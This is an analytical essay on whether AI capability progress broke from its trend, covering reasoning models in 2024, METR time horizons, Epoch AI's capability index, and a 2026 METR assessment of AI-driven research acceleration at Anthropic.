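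A participant who had used broken-line fits suspected the method instead, because the position of the break is often unstable. Few of the breaks in the repeated fits fell after mid-May 2024, which seemed to resolve this concern. But all of those fits assumed that the two lines meet, and dropping models at random doesn't test that assumption.

A jump in September 2024 explains most of the puzzle in the ECI without an earlier cause. METR's data fit a gradual change during 2024 about as well as a sudden one. An early contribution from reinforcement learning is plausible on both measures but is not needed to explain either.

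### Whether the faster progress is a second S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accept that reasoning boosted progress but expect the boost to fade. They model a system's time horizon as

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve, c and g are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without it. Because the two abilities multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep total growth looking exponential after the base has started to level off. In their fit, the base model's S-curve passes its steepest point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve does so in June 2026.

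They also fit one S-curve to METR's record-setting models, and its steepest point falls in June 2025. The S-curve fits the data much more closely than an exponential does, but they measured the error in minutes, so the few models with long horizons dominate the comparison. They also tested the fit on the same data they used to make it.

Later results contradict the single S-curve. An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. This one is steepest in June 2025, when the best horizon was around 100 minutes, so it should level off near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the preprint's data, reached 289 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in February 2026, the same month as the preprint.

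The two-part model allows growth to continue for longer, but the percentage growth rate should already be falling, because an S-curve's percentage growth rate has halved by the time the curve is steepest. The ECI, which rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, shows no such slowdown. The record ECI score rose at 12.6 points a year from December 2024 to December 2025, then at 15 points a year until June 2026.

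Ge and colleagues say that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

*METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training computation. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training computation, the company can increase it tenfold by using 9% more computation in total. If it already uses half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much computation in total.

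### What outsiders could have known

The idea of letting a model reason in writing was public long before September 2024. In 2022, researchers showed that language models often did better when prompted to write out their steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this beat answering directly only above a certain model size. But average performance with written steps improved smoothly as models grew, so someone who had measured both approaches on small models could have anticipated the crossover.

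This made further gains from written reasoning likely, but it gave little indication of what reinforcement learning would add. The first models trained to reason in this way to receive ECI scores, o1-preview and o1-mini, already led the index, so an outsider extrapolating it had no scores showing such models behind older ones.

OpenAI's staff had a prototype by November 2023. Extending the reasoning line back to that month gives a score of about 125.6, close to GPT-4's, and the line crosses the non-reasoning line three months later. This is speculative, because OpenAI published no score for the prototype and its early progress may not have followed a straight line. But under the earlier formula for jumps caused by secrecy, a hidden lead of seven months produces a jump equal to nine months of progress, so secrecy alone could explain a jump of the observed size.

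| Measurement | ECI | METR's time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First published result (by release date) | September 2024, 136.6 | September 2024, 22 minutes |
| Gap to the state of the art | 6.6 points ahead | About 4 minutes ahead |
| Date of crossover | September 2024 in public, perhaps February 2024 in private | September 2024 briefly, December 2024 for good |
| Jump in years at the old rate | 0.7 to 0.8 | None |
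| Slopes before and after | 6 and 14 points a year | Doubling every 7 months, then every 4 |

People who relied on published scores had no warning of reasoning models. Insiders had ten months, and anyone who counted the 2022 work on written reasoning as a sign had about two years. Christiano expected large fields to invest in a new method before it overtook the old ones. OpenAI did invest early, but much of the visible investment came after reasoning models were already ahead. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models.

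Ho and colleagues find that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, even though they chose that date as the worst possible one for the forecast. The error is larger if one extends only the non-reasoning trend, which falls almost 12 points short of GPT-5's score in August 2025.

Once the new slope was visible, extending it worked fairly well. In April 2025, when o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half, a comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* pointed out that the horizon would reach 16 hours in a year if it kept doubling every 3.5 months. The same calculation gives about 10 hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

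### Where the gains were largest

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematics problem often has one correct number. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had also chosen to improve. Progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

Direct comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models suggest that the benefits were broad but uneven. Epoch AI found essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare the two, and gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning models far exceeded the old trend on a mock mathematics contest, but showed little or no advantage at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o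 at personal writing and editing.

Ease of checking doesn't explain every result. Reasoning models also did better on a test of visual physics and on one that asks for varied, creative answers. But benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, because those are easy to score, so a benchmark average will tend to exaggerate the gain on work in general.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds doubling times of two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, so the fast trend is not limited to METR's own software tasks. But these results have the same limitation, because the tasks in all three areas have answers that a computer can score.

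The commenter who projected a 16-hour horizon also guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, but would keep to the old rate of every seven months on more realistic work. Over two years, horizons would grow 64-fold or more on well-defined tasks and about 11-fold on realistic work. The graph for well-defined tasks would then have a pronounced kink that the graph for realistic work would lack.

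## Whether progress broke from its trend again in 2026

Some analysts think AI progress sped up a second time in late 2025 or 2026, mainly because of AI itself. AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, so better systems may lead to faster progress. Analysts can't draw separate trend lines for the old and new methods, as they could with reasoning models, because every leading model now comes from a mix of human and AI research. Nobody has scores for the models that people would have built alone.

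Most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. Its models' scores have probably been rising faster since late 2025, but the change is much less clear for the industry as a whole.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On its chart, Mythos Preview scores about 161, and Claude Opus 4.6, from two months earlier, scores about 153. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, a gain of 8 points would have taken six months, so the model arrived about four months early.

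The model was much closer to the trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI had not published a score for it, but that outsiders had converted Anthropic's figure to about 161, which was probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for that week is at 159.6, so the model was at most about five weeks ahead of the trend. This is not an independent test, because the estimate is based on Anthropic's own scores.

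METR's time horizon measurements don't settle whether progress broke from its trend. Todd expected a horizon of around 40 hours, based on the usual relation between the two measures, and another conversion of Anthropic's scores gave 87 hours. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, METR's data put the frontier at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is almost exactly on trend, because Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to 16.6 in two months at METR's doubling time of 129 days. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a model with a true horizon of 40 hours might have received a similar estimate.

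Todd considered four explanations for the high score on Anthropic's index:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training computation.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, which would keep speeding up progress on such tasks.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. By the rough conversion used earlier for o1, five times the training computation adds about 5 points, which is close to Mythos Preview's lead over the trend. The match is partly misleading, because the old trend already includes some growth in computation. Still, Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back on the old trend, as expected if size had helped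 Mythos Preview.

The choice of benchmarks could also explain why the two indices disagree. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

### How the ratio depends on the chosen date

In the system card describing its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after a chosen model.

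| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The scores are the same in both rows. The ratio more than doubles because the second calculation spreads the gain over a much shorter time.

Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year and one new model lands 5 points above the trend line. If an analyst places the break four months before that model, the 5 points add 15 points a year to the slope, which doubles. If the break is two months before, they add 30 points a year and the slope triples. In general, a one-off jump of J points adds J/w points a year to a slope measured over w years. So if the ratio of the new slope to the old one grows as the break is placed closer to the latest model, the apparent kink may be a one-off jump.

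Data from later models can distinguish a jump from a kink. As w grows, the measured slope falls back after a jump but stays high after a kink. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

### A forecast and two later models

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, scored 167, about six weeks ahead of the line but well inside the interval.

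This is a forecast because the line used no models released after June, but it could have missed a large change. If the slope had doubled in June, the record would have been about 168.6 in September, well inside the interval. If it had doubled in April, the record would have been about 171, just above the upper limit. The forecast is less sensitive to an April doubling than that figure suggests, because models from April to June had already influenced the line. Astra's score is therefore evidence against a very large acceleration, but not against a recent doubling.

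The next record was further from the line. Globaia's chart gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. Epoch AI's line passes 168 in the middle of that month, so the model was about five months ahead. The upper limit of the prediction interval also reaches 174 in mid-November, so the score could be just inside or just outside the interval, depending on the release date and rounding.

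The two scores may not be fully comparable with the line, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but other scores can move by a few points. GPT-4 scored 126 in the September data and 122 on Globaia's chart, though the chart may show the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If the 4-point difference is instead a revision, the 6-point gap from the line at the top of the scale should be read with caution. A fairer check would refit the line to the pre-July models using the November edition.

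### METR's study inside Anthropic

Outsiders learned much more on 5 November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including training computation, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The slope on Anthropic's index had risen from about 15 to about 29 points a year, an estimated ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

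That interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Globaia, METR sees two ways to interpret the 1.4. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, 1.4 is closer to the truth, because some of Anthropic's later progress was catching up. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

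Epoch AI's scores partly support the first interpretation. Anthropic's best public score rose by only 5 points in the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. That score was then 3 points behind GPT-5's. A slow period just before the break makes the later slope look steeper.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single step at Mythos Preview and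 no other change, but that this reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

A jump may still explain part of the gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and may be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent results than it seems to.

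METR could publish little of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

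### Whether AI caused the change

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That makes it less likely that larger training runs explain the whole change, though a single large run might still have produced a jump. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by helping researchers rather than working alone. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

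These claims are hard to reconcile with a second straight line. If 80% of a doubling comes from AI, then AI alone multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7, and all other causes together multiply it by 1.15. If the slope had already doubled in October 2025, when AI contributed much less, the other causes must have weakened almost as fast as AI's contribution grew. It seems more likely that the slope has been rising gradually, or that an early jump makes the first part of the line look too steep. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased further.

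Another check on the 80% is how much progress should speed up when researchers become more productive. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to u^a, where u is the gain in researchers' productivity. The exponent a is below 1 because progress also depends on computation. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace would take a gain about ten times as large, which implies an exponent of roughly 0.19. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought a true fourfold gain would raise the pace 1.75-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.40.

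| Gain in researchers' productivity | Pace with exponent 0.19 | Pace with exponent 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 times (staff estimate, April) | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| 12 times (staff estimate, October) | 1.6 | 2.7 |

METR's 1.7 falls within the range for October. But the October figure comes from informal polls that METR regards as very weak evidence, and Greenblatt's estimate for April was only 40% of what staff reported. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion in October, the pace would be between 1.3 and 1.9 times the old one. AI assistance could explain anywhere from about a third to most of the doubling.

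A rival explanation that doesn't depend on AI assistance comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. In it, nostalgebraist argues that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic had no visible break until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. The second break might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later, in which case each company has sped up only once.

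If this account is right, OpenAI's slope should not have changed again, but the size of any change depends on where one places the break. OpenAI's best score rose by 12.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025, and by 18.4 points a year from then to Astra, or 1.4 times as fast. If the break is at GPT-5.2 Pro, two months later, the slopes are 14.8 and 16.4, and the second is only 1.1 times the first. Anthropic's public scores are similarly sensitive to which model ends the record. Its slope after September 2025 is 1.7 times the earlier one if the record ends with Claude Fable 5 in June, but 1.3 times if it ends with Opus 4.8, released twelve days before.

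OpenAI's record thus fits either no second break or a fairly mild one. The delayed-training account also has to explain why Anthropic's trend did not bend sooner, since the company released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning only later, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates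 the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as one of the investigators, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If the threshold counts only acceleration due to AI, METR's central figures fall slightly short, at 1.7. Both numbers are too uncertain for that difference to mean much. Crossing a fixed threshold also can't show whether a trend has bent, since a smooth acceleration would cross it too.

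In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk from fully automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. One of its objections was that the report's argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation.

Few forecasters expected a doubling this soon. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave less than a 4% chance of such a fast pace by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now put AI's contribution five months ahead of AI 2027, their earlier scenario of very rapid progress. They had benchmark scores and public data on how AI was helping researchers, but only people at Anthropic could see the unreleased models.

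### Level and rate on real work

Ramez Naam, a critic of the forecasts of imminent superintelligence, thinks the benchmarks are misleading about both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the tasks AI can complete at work are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

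How capable AI is on real tasks is a separate question from how fast it is improving. If AI can handle real tasks only a tenth as long as benchmark tasks, and both lengths double every four months, it is less capable on real tasks but improving at the same rate. On a logarithmic axis the two lines are parallel, and a kink in one would appear in the other. Naam's evidence on growth is therefore more relevant to a change in slope than his evidence on current ability.

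That evidence covers only four months. It also compares real work with a forecast rather than with the earlier trend in real work, so progress there might have accelerated while remaining below the forecast. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right.

Better benchmarks may not arrive quickly. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

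### What later scores could show

According to METR's figures, Anthropic's index was about 14 points above its old trend by October 2026, a year after the break. The index could have gained that lead in several ways, which imply very different later scores. In the table, the old slope is 15 points a year.

| What happened | Lead in October 2026 | Lead in April 2027 | Lead in October 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
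| A temporary burst, then the old slope | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A jump of about 9 points in April 2026, then a slope 1.63 times the old one | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| A kink in October 2025 to 29 points a year | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| A smooth acceleration since October 2025 | 14 | 32 | 56 |

The smooth case assumes that the slope keeps rising by the same amount each year. Within six months, it would be 11 points above the kink, about twice the distance from Epoch AI's September forecast to the upper end of its prediction interval. The temporary burst would be 7 points below the kink. But the kink and the jump with a milder kink would differ by only 2 points, and by less than 5 after a full year, so it might take several more models to tell them apart.

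A deliberate slowdown could confuse the comparison, because it would flatten the curve even if AI were making research more productive than ever. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown in September.

Scores from other companies would help identify the cause. If reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic late, Anthropic's slope should settle near its present value and OpenAI's should not double again. If AI assistance is responsible, each company's slope should rise as its researchers get better internal models, and should keep rising unless computation or some other input limits it. Testing this requires each model's score and dated records of how much of the work on it AI did. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report with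 the company's own analysis of its pace. He also defended withholding exactly what is driving the speed-up, so the report may leave out these records.
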